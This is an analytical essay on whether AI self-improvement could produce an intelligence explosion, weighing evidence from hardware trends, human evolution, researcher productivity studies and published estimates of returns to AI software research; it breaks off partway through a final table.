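More research can produce faster hardware without producing much more intelligence. Thompson and colleagues (2022) compared computing power with performance over time in five areas: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. According to Thorstad, they found that computing power had grown exponentially in every area while performance had improved only linearly.

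Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds one point to intelligence as a whole. The ratio form of the thesis would then be very hard to satisfy. Going from 10 points to 11 would take one doubling, but going from 100 to 110, also a 10% gain, would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much computing power. The difference form would be easier to satisfy, since each generation would need only the same number of doublings as the last.

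For chess and Go, "linearly" refers to Elo ratings, which are a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so programs whose ratings rose linearly improved exponentially in strength. The other three areas do not use Elo, so this objection does not apply to them. Thorstad also replies to those who prefer another scale. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so anyone who thinks that intelligence rises in proportion to hardware must say that computers became about 33 million times more intelligent. They must then explain what "intelligence" means here, and why gains in it should bring proportionate gains in design ability. He challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure on which performance has consistently grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, though it covers a narrow range of tasks.

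Computing power is also only one of the inputs that designers can improve. Yudkowsky compares IBM's Deep Blue, which had an Elo rating of around 2,700 and used 11.8 billion operations per second, with a later chess program, Deep Rybka 3, which had a rating of about 3,200 and used 2.4 billion. Better algorithms had therefore added about 500 points with about a fifth of the computing power. The thesis is about everything a better designer can improve, and the results from Thompson and colleagues do not separate the gains that came from algorithms. However, one pair of chess programs cannot show how long such gains will continue.

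The links from research to hardware and from hardware to intelligence both matter in a dispute between Thorstad and Bostrom. Bostrom's model says that the rate at which intelligence rises is equal to

optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposed that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while the effort stays constant, a rate he considered roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. This requires recalcitrance to fall in inverse proportion to intelligence. If the system then takes over its own design, so that effort rises in proportion to intelligence, the growth exponent p is 2 and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

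Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant and that transistors are not intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth. His conclusion depends almost entirely on the objection about transistors. If the number of transistors did measure intelligence, the eighteenfold rise in effort would lower p only from 2 to about 1.8, because the effort per added transistor still fell enormously. But if each doubling of transistors adds only one point of intelligence, each point takes about 14% more effort than the last. Effort that rises in proportion to intelligence cannot keep up, so growth is slower than exponential.

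### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky relies on a case in which intelligence itself improved. Natural selection turned *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor of humans, into *Homo erectus* and then into modern humans, *Homo sapiens*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The first of these steps took about 3.2 million years and the second about 1.8 million.
2. If returns had diminished sharply, the second step would have taken much longer than the first or brought much less improvement.
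3. It did neither, so returns to natural selection did not diminish sharply over this range.
4. Engineers will find it no harder than natural selection did to make such improvements.
5. An AI that improves itself will put more design ability into the task as it becomes more intelligent.
6. Its progress will therefore speed up.

Yudkowsky admits that the two improvements are hard to quantify, so he compares them using brain size, which rose at a steady or slightly increasing rate, and signs of ability such as tools, campfires and throats suited to speech. He also argues that if returns diminished sharply, other species should have been catching up. Chimpanzees would by now be using a simple language, because the first steps towards language would have been much easier than the later ones.

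The growth of the human brain is also evidence against sharply diminishing returns to intelligence, though Yudkowsky concedes that it does little to determine the exact shape of the curve. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with less energy, and extra thinking brought little benefit, the species would do best to shrink the brain and save the energy. Human ancestors instead evolved brains about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better mental "algorithms" made larger brains more worthwhile. He compares this to the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

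However, selection for intelligence may not have stayed equally strong. As human ancestors did more with their brains, competition among them probably depended more on intelligence and less on other traits. If selection for intelligence became ten times as strong, the returns to selection could have fallen to a tenth without any slowdown in the fossil record.

Yudkowsky replies with the mathematics of how mutations spread. A mutation with a fitness advantage of s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance is 0.6% and the time is about 8,750 generations. If the benefit from each improvement had become tiny, evolution would have nearly stopped. But the formula measures advantage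 in reproductive success, not intelligence, and a tiny gain in intelligence could bring a large gain in offspring if mates preferred whoever seemed even slightly cleverer. Yudkowsky accepts that this may have happened to some degree.

A selection effect also applies, because nobody exists to observe the planets where intelligence failed to evolve. Yudkowsky illustrates it with people who have five hours to pick five locks, when each lock takes more than five hours on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, even if one was ten times as hard as another. Hard steps in evolution would likewise appear evenly spaced over the Earth's history. On this reasoning, the time from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is too short to contain a hard step, so the effect does little to weaken his case.

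The inference from evolution to engineering is more doubtful. Engineers can plan ahead, so Yudkowsky expects them to find every stage easier than evolution did, but he notes that this doesn't settle how hard the stages are relative to each other. Engineers might take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, far less than evolution took, and then another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. He would be astonished if this happened, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture, so anyone who could build the earlier brain would have done most of the work needed for the later one. This is a good reason to expect a short second stage if engineers build something like a brain, but a weaker one if they build systems with a very different mix of strengths, such as a system that writes excellent code but chooses research questions badly.

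The evidence also ends at the human level. Yudkowsky says there is no known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just after that point. His claim is plausible for machines slightly more intelligent than humans, but it is less informative about machines well beyond that level. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example also applies here.

The gap that matters most for the proportionality thesis is at the fifth premise. Natural selection did not become a better designer as the brains it produced improved, so its record can show how intelligence responds to a given amount of design effort, but not how much more a smarter designer would contribute. Suppose that intelligence rises in a straight line under steady effort. The fossil record would be the same whether a mind's design ability is proportional to its intelligence or only to the square root of its intelligence (p = 0.5), but a self-improving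 mind's intelligence would grow exponentially in the first case and more slowly in the second.

### Designing machines and teaching teachers

The "superteacher" parody, in which better teachers train still better teachers without limit, is a useful test of these arguments. Almost nobody expects this to happen, so an argument that would support it equally well is not enough to establish the thesis for machines.

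Chalmers's own arguments fail this test when applied to teaching. Small differences between teachers may sometimes lead to large differences between their pupils, present teaching methods are probably not close to the best possible, and a teacher can invent an entirely new method instead of gradually refining an old one. These claims are all plausible, but, as Chalmers suggested, teaching may still have diminishing returns because the human brain has limited capacity.

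Yudkowsky's work suggests a possible difference between teaching and AI design. Teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have. Yudkowsky points out that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the basic algorithms their neurons run. An AI designer could make the corresponding changes to its successor, which removes the particular limit that Chalmers had in mind for teaching.

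Machines also keep the gains of earlier machines. Each human pupil starts almost from nothing and spends many years learning, mostly through slow channels such as speech, so a teacher's skill can be lost in a single generation. Engineers can copy a program exactly and improve the copy. Diminishing returns produce a ceiling in the model where each generation's level replaces the last, but not in the model where each generation adds to what exists. Teaching is closer to the first model, and software is closer to the second.

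These differences are good reasons not to infer a ceiling for AI from any ceiling for teaching. They do not show that the design elasticity is at least 1, because even if a designer can change everything about its successor, each change may help less than the last. They also apply to some ways of improving AI more than to others. Bostrom suggested that an AI could improve by absorbing much more knowledge, such as the contents of the Library of Congress. Thorstad replied that humanity already has that library, and that its contents have helped us only to a limited extent. A machine that could improve its successors only by giving them more to read would be in much the same position as a teacher.

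## Whether returns to more researchers reveal returns to smarter ones

The historical record mostly shows what happens when people add researchers. Drug companies and chip makers hired more scientists year after year, and economists compared the growth of the workforce with the growth of its results. The proportionality thesis is about what happens when the designers become more intelligent. Anyone who uses the record to judge the thesis has to assume something about how the two changes compare.

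A laboratory with 100 AI researchers could add research labour by running 1,000 of them, by running the same 100 at ten times the speed, or by replacing them with 100 smarter ones, who think of experiments that would never have occurred to the others. In a model that has a single quantity for research labour, all three count as the same kind of increase.

### Better AI counted as more labour

In the usual growth model for automated research, better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same hardware. This makes data on human research usable, because research workforces have often grown in the past.

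*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion", in which no researcher has to become more intelligent. Ord calls it "something of a lower bound" on what might happen. At every point, the AI systems could also research how to increase their own intelligence, and the best strategy presumably combines both kinds of work.

The lower bound assumes that the extra option of making researchers smarter can't slow down anyone who is free to ignore it. If this is right, evidence that more labour alone would make progress accelerate also supports acceleration when researchers can become smarter. But evidence that more labour alone would not be enough doesn't show that an intelligence explosion would fail, because it gives a lower bound rather than a best estimate, and actual progress might be much faster.

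However, the bound is only as reliable as the labour model. If a thousand extra researchers have no computers left for their experiments, progress can fall below what the model predicts. The bound also applies to the pace of technology, not to the intelligence of machines. A labour explosion could run from start to finish with every researcher exactly as intelligent as the first, so we could infer nothing from it about how the design function D rises.

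Cunningham and colleagues keep ability separate for longer. They also write their condition for accelerating growth as a product of three elasticities, which has to be above 1:

1. how strongly technology responds to research effort over the long run, which is r in Jones's model of innovation;
2. how strongly research effort responds to the capabilities of AI systems;
3. how strongly those capabilities respond to better algorithms.

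Past research by humans can provide an estimate of the first elasticity, but only by assuming that human researchers, AI researchers and experimental computing all interact with existing technology in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues state this assumption openly and combine the three inputs into one measure of effort. Returns to intelligence enter through the second elasticity. If the first elasticity were 0.8 and the third were 1, for example, the second would have to be above 1.25. Cunningham and colleagues say the form of this relationship is unclear because the returns to intelligence and the differences between humans and AI systems are both poorly understood. They hope to measure the elasticity directly, without first needing a theory of intelligence.

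### Two exponents

A simple formula shows what data on numbers leave open. Let N be the number of researchers and q their ability, and suppose that their output is

N^λ · q^μ.

The exponent λ describes returns to the number of researchers, and μ describes returns to their ability, q. Suppose a field quadruples its workforce, q stays the same, and output doubles. Then λ is 0.5, but this result fits any value of μ because q never changed.

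A 10% gain in ability multiplies output by 1.1^μ. To get the same increase by hiring, a laboratory would have to multiply its workforce by 1.1^(μ/λ). If λ is 0.5, it would need 10% more researchers when μ is 0.5 and 77% more when μ is 3. The table gives the required increase in the workforce.

| Returns to numbers, λ | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 37% | 159% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 21% | 77% |
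| 0.8 | 6% | 13% | 43% |

Anyone who counts a researcher with twice the ability as two researchers assumes that μ equals λ. This may be roughly right for some kinds of work, but data on the number of researchers cannot support it.

It can also determine whether growth accelerates. Let λ be 0.5 and β, the rate at which improvements become harder to find, be 0.7. If better software only adds researchers, the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β, or 0.8, and percentage growth slows. If better software instead raises researchers' ability in proportion while their number stays fixed, the exponent is 1 + μ − β. This is also 0.8 if μ is 0.5, but if μ is 3, it is 3.3 and percentage growth would accelerate sharply.

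These values of μ are meaningful only once we choose a scale for ability. If we replaced every ability score with its square, μ would be half as large, even though the researchers would produce exactly what they did before. μ also relates a designer's ability to its research output, whereas the design elasticity e in the ratio form of the thesis relates that ability to the intelligence of the best machine it can design. If 1% more output made the best design only 0.25% more intelligent, then even with μ at 3 the design elasticity would be 0.75, and the thesis would fail.

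Even λ is hard to measure, because a growing field may have to hire less able people, and its record then mixes the effect of numbers with the effect of ability. The newsletter *Does AI speed up research?* argues that doubling the number of researchers does not double output because the best researchers have far better judgement than the last ones hired. Suppose that λ is 0.8 and μ is 3, but that average ability falls by 10% whenever the workforce doubles. Output then rises by only 27% per doubling, and an economist who counted heads would conclude that λ is 0.34. Copies of one AI system are all equally able, so they would avoid this loss, but they might duplicate one another's work more than people do because they think alike.

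### When numbers can replace ability

How many ordinary researchers equal one outstanding researcher depends a great deal on whether the ordinary ones can divide up the problem. Suppose a proof requires ten insights in a row, and an ordinary mathematician has a 50% chance of finding each one, while a better mathematician has a 90% chance. If each has to find all ten alone and gets only one attempt, the ordinary mathematician has about a one in a thousand chance of success and the better one has about a one in three chance. It would take around 440 ordinary mathematicians for the chance that at least one succeeds to match the better mathematician's. For a proof with twenty insights, it would take about 136,000.

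But if anyone who finds an insight can write it down for the others, the advantage almost disappears. Ordinary mathematicians then need two attempts per insight on average, or 20 for the whole proof, and better ones need about 11. Much of science works this way, and publication exists partly to make it possible. The case for a very high μ therefore depends on problems that people cannot divide into steps, or on ideas that are hard to explain to others.

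Yudkowsky gives reasons to think that such obstacles are common. A listener has to reconstruct much of the thinking that the speaker has already done, and each new scientist has to relearn what others know. A single mind that holds the whole problem avoids this duplicated work. (So do AI systems that can copy knowledge directly from one another, so this advantage of AI may raise λ as well as μ.)

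He also argues that some people are unable to understand certain ideas. Given unlimited time and paper, a person who could never understand linear algebra could in principle simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and get the right answers, but would still not understand linear algebra. A crowd of such people would be in a similar position, and would not have unlimited time. If research on intelligence requires ideas of this kind, adding researchers below the required level would contribute nothing towards them, and a formula with constant exponents would be wrong in principle.

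In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team". Yudkowsky uses the game to compare one outstanding mind with many ordinary ones. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated them, and another master advised. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Although the team lost, its numbers clearly helped, because it played far better than its best members could have played alone.

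Kasparov's victory is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online forum during the game, while the team had no access to his thoughts. Most of the voters were also too weak to add anything to the analysis, and a majority vote is a poor way to combine expert opinions. Even a fair contest would not determine μ. If we treat playing strength as output and λ is 0.5, 5,000 typical voters together produce about 71 times as much as one, so Kasparov's victory would suggest that he produced more than 71 times as much as a typical voter. To calculate μ, we would also need to know the ratio of his ability to a typical voter's.

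Yudkowsky claims more broadly that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. As evidence, he suggests that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. He admits that this is an impression, and it covers many fields he knows only from a distance. The pattern he describes could arise because problems have become harder, because discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, or because funding and bureaucracy waste much of the extra effort. If he is right that λ is low, then, as the first row of the table shows, each gain in ability replaces more researchers. But this is because extra researchers add so little, which is no reason to think that extra ability adds a great deal.

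### Where greater ability would help little

Returns to more researchers may also overstate returns to smarter ones. In some fields, everyone is waiting for the same experiment. Yudkowsky mentions particle physics, which depends on expensive accelerators, and the parts of astronomy that depend on space telescopes. Smarter scientists might ask better questions or learn more from existing data, but they would still need instruments to collect new data.

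The gain from choosing experiments better can have a limit too. Suppose a laboratory can afford 100 equally costly experiments a year, and five of them usually produce a useful result. A researcher who doubled that success rate would add as many useful results as a second laboratory. But a researcher who never chose a bad experiment would still get only 100 useful results a year, twenty times as many as before. Further gains would have to come from experiments that are more informative or cost less. Such experiments may well exist, but μ would not stay constant at every level of intelligence.

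The easy discoveries may also be gone. In the "intelligence fizzle" scenario that Yudkowsky describes without endorsing, engineers build an AI with von Neumann's ability, but it does much less interesting work than he did because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Millions of copies achieve only a little more than one, and people decide that such machines are not worth their cost. In the formula, a shortage of easy discoveries would reduce the output from any N and q, so it would not by itself make μ smaller than λ. It would do so only if the remaining problems mainly required patient searching, which many ordinary researchers can do as well as a few brilliant ones.

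### Researchers who are only faster

If a whole team thinks ten times as fast and never has to wait for anything, it will do ten years' work in one year, whatever the value of λ. The same events happen sooner, so the researchers duplicate no more of one another's work than before. With λ at 0.5, a team working at normal speed would need 100 times as many members to match that output. A model that counts a researcher at double speed as two researchers therefore understates the value of speed in such cases.

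Yudkowsky attributes this to "serial causal depth", the number of events that can happen one after another. Some discoveries are possible only after others, and adding people does not remove the wait, though a faster team gets through the sequence sooner. He notes that Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to produce new chips twice as fast. He infers that the company expected its best future ideas to depend on discoveries it had not yet made.

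How much of this advantage remains depends on how often researchers have to wait. Yudkowsky suggests looking at which laboratories close at night. A laboratory that closes so its staff can sleep isn't using its equipment fully, so its limit is probably human thinking. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, so doubling their speed of thought might not speed up their work. Since most laboratories do close at night, he concludes that instruments are not the main limit in most fields. His conclusion holds for researchers who think at human speed, but researchers who think a thousand times faster would have to wait for equipment in nearly every laboratory.

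Working faster would still not help a team with an idea that none of its members could understand, so even if evidence about faster researchers existed, it would not test the thesis.

### Olympiad scores and later discoveries

Studies of people can measure returns to ability more directly. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people whose last appearance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. Contestants in the Olympiad are school students who try to solve six problems, and the average score was 16 out of 42 points. They compared the scores with what the contestants had achieved in mathematics by 2015, adjusting for country and year of competition.

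Each extra point went with 2.6% more publications, 4.3% more citations, and a one-percentage-point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate. At these rates, ten points go with about 30% more publications and 54% more citations. The rarest achievements rose most steeply with score. An extra point went with a 0.03-percentage-point higher chance of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, an increase of about 15% of the average contestant's chance. Gold medallists at the Olympiad were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments.

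Points on the hardest problems were also better predictors than points on the others. In the study's appendix, Agarwal and Gaule report that a point on one of the two hardest problems added 0.07 percentage points to the chance of a Fields Medal, compared with 0.02 for a point on an easier one. This suggests that exceptional work depends more on ability than routine work does. But fewer than a dozen people in the sample won the medal, so these figures are rough.

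Success at the Olympiad may itself have helped contestants' careers. Agarwal and Gaule tested this by comparing contestants who narrowly won a medal, or a better medal, with those who narrowly missed it. They found no clear effect on later publications, but the estimate is so imprecise that it allows for anything from about 12% fewer to 17% more.

We can use these results, taken at face value, to calculate μ for publications. The average score is 16, so a 10% gain is 1.6 points, which goes with about 4% more publications and gives a μ of about 0.4. But a contestant who scores zero is still good enough at mathematics to represent a country, so zero points cannot mean zero ability. If we add 84 points to every score to allow for this, the average becomes 100, a 10% gain becomes 10 points, and μ rises to about 2.7. Nothing in the study favours either starting point, so we can't tell from it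 whether output rises more or less than proportionately with ability.

The results also may not apply to people in general, because everyone in the sample had qualified for a national team. About 78% of the contestants never took a doctorate in mathematics, and they often lack publications because they had a different career, not because they failed at research. Higher scorers may publish more partly because they are keener to become mathematicians, which would make ability look more important than it is. Luck on the six problems has the opposite effect because it adds noise to the scores. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean a teenager's problem-solving ability, whether innate or learned through practice.

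Circumstances mattered about as much as large differences in score. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score, roughly the difference associated with 13 points in the study's estimates. A researcher's output evidently depends on more than q and N, and an AI system without enough computing power might likewise achieve far less than its ability would allow.

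### A few people with most of the results

Scientific output is very unevenly distributed, even within this selected group. According to Agarwal and Gaule, the average contestant had 3.3 publications and 35 citations, but the highest totals were 264 publications and 11,062 citations. One person received about 7% of all the citations. If modest differences in ability caused these differences in output, μ would have to be large.

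But a skewed distribution can have other causes. Well-known papers attract further citations because they are well known, and a good first job brings better colleagues and more time for research. Modest advantages can also multiply. Someone who is twice as good as a colleague at choosing problems, solving them, explaining the results and finding collaborators may produce sixteen times as much, even if output is only proportional to each skill (an exponent of 1). This counts as a high return to ability only if a more intelligent researcher would be better at all four.

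Other studies leave the size of the effect uncertain. Agarwal and Gaule mention research on Finnish army recruits, which found that spatial reasoning scores correlated significantly but fairly weakly with later becoming an inventor. They also cite an American study that found a link between children's third-grade mathematics scores and later patents. Both results concern only whether someone became an inventor, so neither shows how much better the ablest people's inventions were. An older study, from 1926, estimated the IQs of 300 people who had made outstanding contributions to science. Because it included only people who had succeeded, it cannot show how many equally intelligent people made no such contribution.

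These studies also share a limitation with the Turing example. Even an accurate value of μ for humans would cover only the range from ordinary people to the best living mathematicians.

### Models of research judgement

Some recent work on AI treats the quality of research as a separate variable. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates coding, which determines how quickly a company can run experiments, from "research taste", which determines how much it learns from each one. Taste includes setting research directions, choosing experiments and interpreting their results. In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments.

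Taste therefore has an exponent of 1, but only because the model measures it by the value of each experiment. How quickly taste rises as AI systems improve is still uncertain. If the rate of experiments is fixed and taste rises in proportion to A^m, the growth exponent is 1 + m − β. Progress then accelerates if m is greater than β, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this a "taste-only singularity", which can happen with no extra computing power and no further improvement in coding.

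The model's simulations range from rapid progress, with superintelligence arriving within months of AI that matches the best human researchers, to a fizzle, in which further progress needs more computing power. The fastest simulations usually include a taste-only singularity. Further improvements in coding matter less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The modelers therefore consider taste more informative than the efficiency trends that other models rely on. They also say that only some of the model's settings are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

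The model also has to extend a human scale beyond humans. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one. This definition is clear, but someone still has to decide how much more valuable each experiment becomes at skill levels no researcher has reached.

Estimating m from Jaffe and Sherburn's measurements of experimental taste, which doubled about every three months in the leading models, also requires knowing how much AI systems improved in other respects over the same period. At that rate, taste grows sixteenfold in a year. If A grew tenfold in that year, m would be about 1.2, and if it grew a hundredfold, m would be about 0.6. This calculation assumes that better software caused the whole gain in taste, but human researchers and larger training runs probably contributed.

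How well someone chooses research problems is harder to measure. One approach is to ask experts, as Baig and colleagues did. According to Anthropic, another researcher had rated both proposals in 50 of the pairs in their test, and the researchers agreed on the better one in 83% of these. Another approach is to wait for results. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* tests whether language models can predict which papers will gain citations fastest, as a sign of which ideas were worth pursuing. But citations also reward fashionable topics, so a model could do well by predicting what researchers will like. The same article notes that there has been little work on how much an improvement in taste would speed up AI research.

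Taste and the number of researchers may also be less separate than the formula implies. Researchers acquire much of their judgement by seeing how experiments turn out, and that judgement goes out of date as their field changes. If the same is true of AI systems, q will depend partly on how many experiments their developers can run. A laboratory that runs out of computing power will then find it harder both to make its AI researchers smarter and to keep them busy.

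## What measured returns to AI research show

Researchers have almost no direct data on how a designer's intelligence affects the intelligence of what it designs, but they do have figures for how much AI research people have done and how much AI software has improved. From these they estimate r, the returns to research effort, which must be above 1 for fully automated research to accelerate. If r is 2, for example, twice as much research makes the software four times as efficient.

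### Estimates from published papers

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding success. They used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research effort, and measured results by software efficiency, which rises as programs need less computing to reach the same performance. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest, 1.89 for language models, means that efficiency rose 3.7-fold when research doubled.

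The 90% range is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had already argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their range for r as 1 to 4 and lists it beside other published estimates. These include one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden for computer vision and one by Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess. (Ordinary software is a reasonable place to look, since Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls software research arguably the closest proxy for AI development.)

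| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

The data behind such figures are weak. A count of papers in one field misses ideas that come from another. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", which owe much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count might raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so the same progress would have taken fewer doublings of effort. Chan and colleagues describe a different bias, which would make r look too high. Computing power grew very fast over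 the same years, and some methods help large models much more than small ones, so part of the apparent return to research may come from the growth in computing power.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that does not depend on papers. After late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If computing counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, r is about 0.96. This estimate leaves out what OpenAI learned from researchers elsewhere.

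All these figures compare software efficiency with the amount of research. They are therefore evidence about a labour explosion, which is related to the proportionality thesis, but not about the thesis itself. Ho and Whitfill point out that accounting for intelligence could raise or lower r. Smarter researchers might be worth far more than extra ones, which would raise r. But measuring output as intelligence instead of efficiency would lower r if, as is plausible, intelligence has grown much more slowly.

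### Ten times today's pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculated what the estimates would imply if AI did all the research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The percentage growth rate of software quality, A, then rises in proportion to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

The calculation starts from a recent estimate that software improvements take 4.5 months to double the efficiency of training. The following doublings would take 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months, and so on. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

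The projection assumes that r stays at about 1.4 and that nothing else holds research back. The pace rises tenfold only after software quality has risen more than 360-fold, so r has to hold steady over a very long stretch of improvement. The same equation predicts infinite software quality after about 19 months, so it must fail by then, but the projection needs it to stay accurate until shortly before. Ho and Whitfill make a related criticism of the underlying model, which puts no limit on how much research people can do in parallel. Even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments.

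The 17-month estimate also depends on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio, r. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Tadepalli assumes that λ is at most 1, to allow for duplicated work. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. If r were 0.73, the bottom of the range for computer vision, with β still at 1.01, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take eight years.

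The projection may be too cautious in one respect, since it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when the AI researchers first take over. Chan and colleagues estimate that this AI workforce could match 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate divides the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day, about ten trillion, by the number that AI systems have used on a task that takes a researcher a working day, about half a million. It assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than today's.

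### If experiments are the scarce input

Researchers test many of their ideas by running experiments, which need computing power. In a software-only explosion, the number of AI researchers grows while the stock of chips stays the same, so each researcher has less and less computing power for experiments.

If only labour grows, a simple correction divides every estimate of r by three. The count of papers stands for all research effort, including computing. Ho and Whitfill estimate that leading companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing and one third on people. If companies divide their money efficiently, 1% more computing adds about 0.67% to research effort and 1% more labour adds about 0.33%. The correction lowers the figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of its range from 3.21 to 1.07.

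This correction assumes that a given percentage of extra labour always helps by the same amount, however scarce computing becomes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 2 and computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory uses about 2% more computing per employee.

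If σ is above 1, labour replaces computing well enough that the usual condition on r applies. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of computing limits total research effort however many AI researchers there are, and growth can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas become easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because if ideas did become easier to find, a constant number of human researchers would have been enough for an explosion.

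One study used data on staff, wages, and the amount and price of computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. It estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing. With computing measured in raw operations, σ was 2.58, which suggests that the two are good substitutes. With computing measured by how many experiments a laboratory could run at nearly the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the study's model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

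The two results differ because, relative to wages, computing operations became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Laboratories bought far more operations per employee, as one would expect if computing can replace staff. The experiments became more expensive because they were nearly the size of the largest models, which grew very quickly. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments.

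Neither estimate is reliable. If raw operations were the right measure, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should have left σ unchanged, but σ changed. The estimate based on large experiments has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how computing divides between research and training, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year, which assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. They say their robustness checks all gave similar results, but a different way of calculating computing prices lowers the 2.58 estimate to 0.89, below the threshold.

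Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of the largest model predicts what will work in that model, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. That would help greatly, but Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the condition for an explosion. The AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but also make the largest models effectively larger.

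A value of σ slightly below 1 still leaves room for a large acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula equivalent to a σ of about 0.83. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. That limit would rule out a singularity, but it would allow three decades of progress in a year, which most people would call an explosion.

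### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that most estimates of r combine. AI systems can become more efficient, doing more with the same amount of computing on research tasks they already perform. They can also become more capable, which in his model means they can perform a larger share of the tasks research requires.

In this model an explosion needs gains in both efficiency and capability. If AI can do half of the tasks, then with Tadepalli's central value for how well tasks can replace one another, unlimited free AI labour would raise research output to about six times what the human researchers could manage alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Efficiency gains alone are therefore limited by the work that only people can do. Capability gains alone are not enough either, because the same amount of computing has to cover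 all the tasks that AI systems take on.

Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1. Tadepalli estimated the returns for efficiency by comparing two growth rates. The computing that AI needs for a given task has recently fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the research workforce has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors is 1.07.

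He uses METR's time horizon to measure capability. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he credits 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting returns are 3.45, well above the threshold.

| | Central value | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
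|---|---|---|---|
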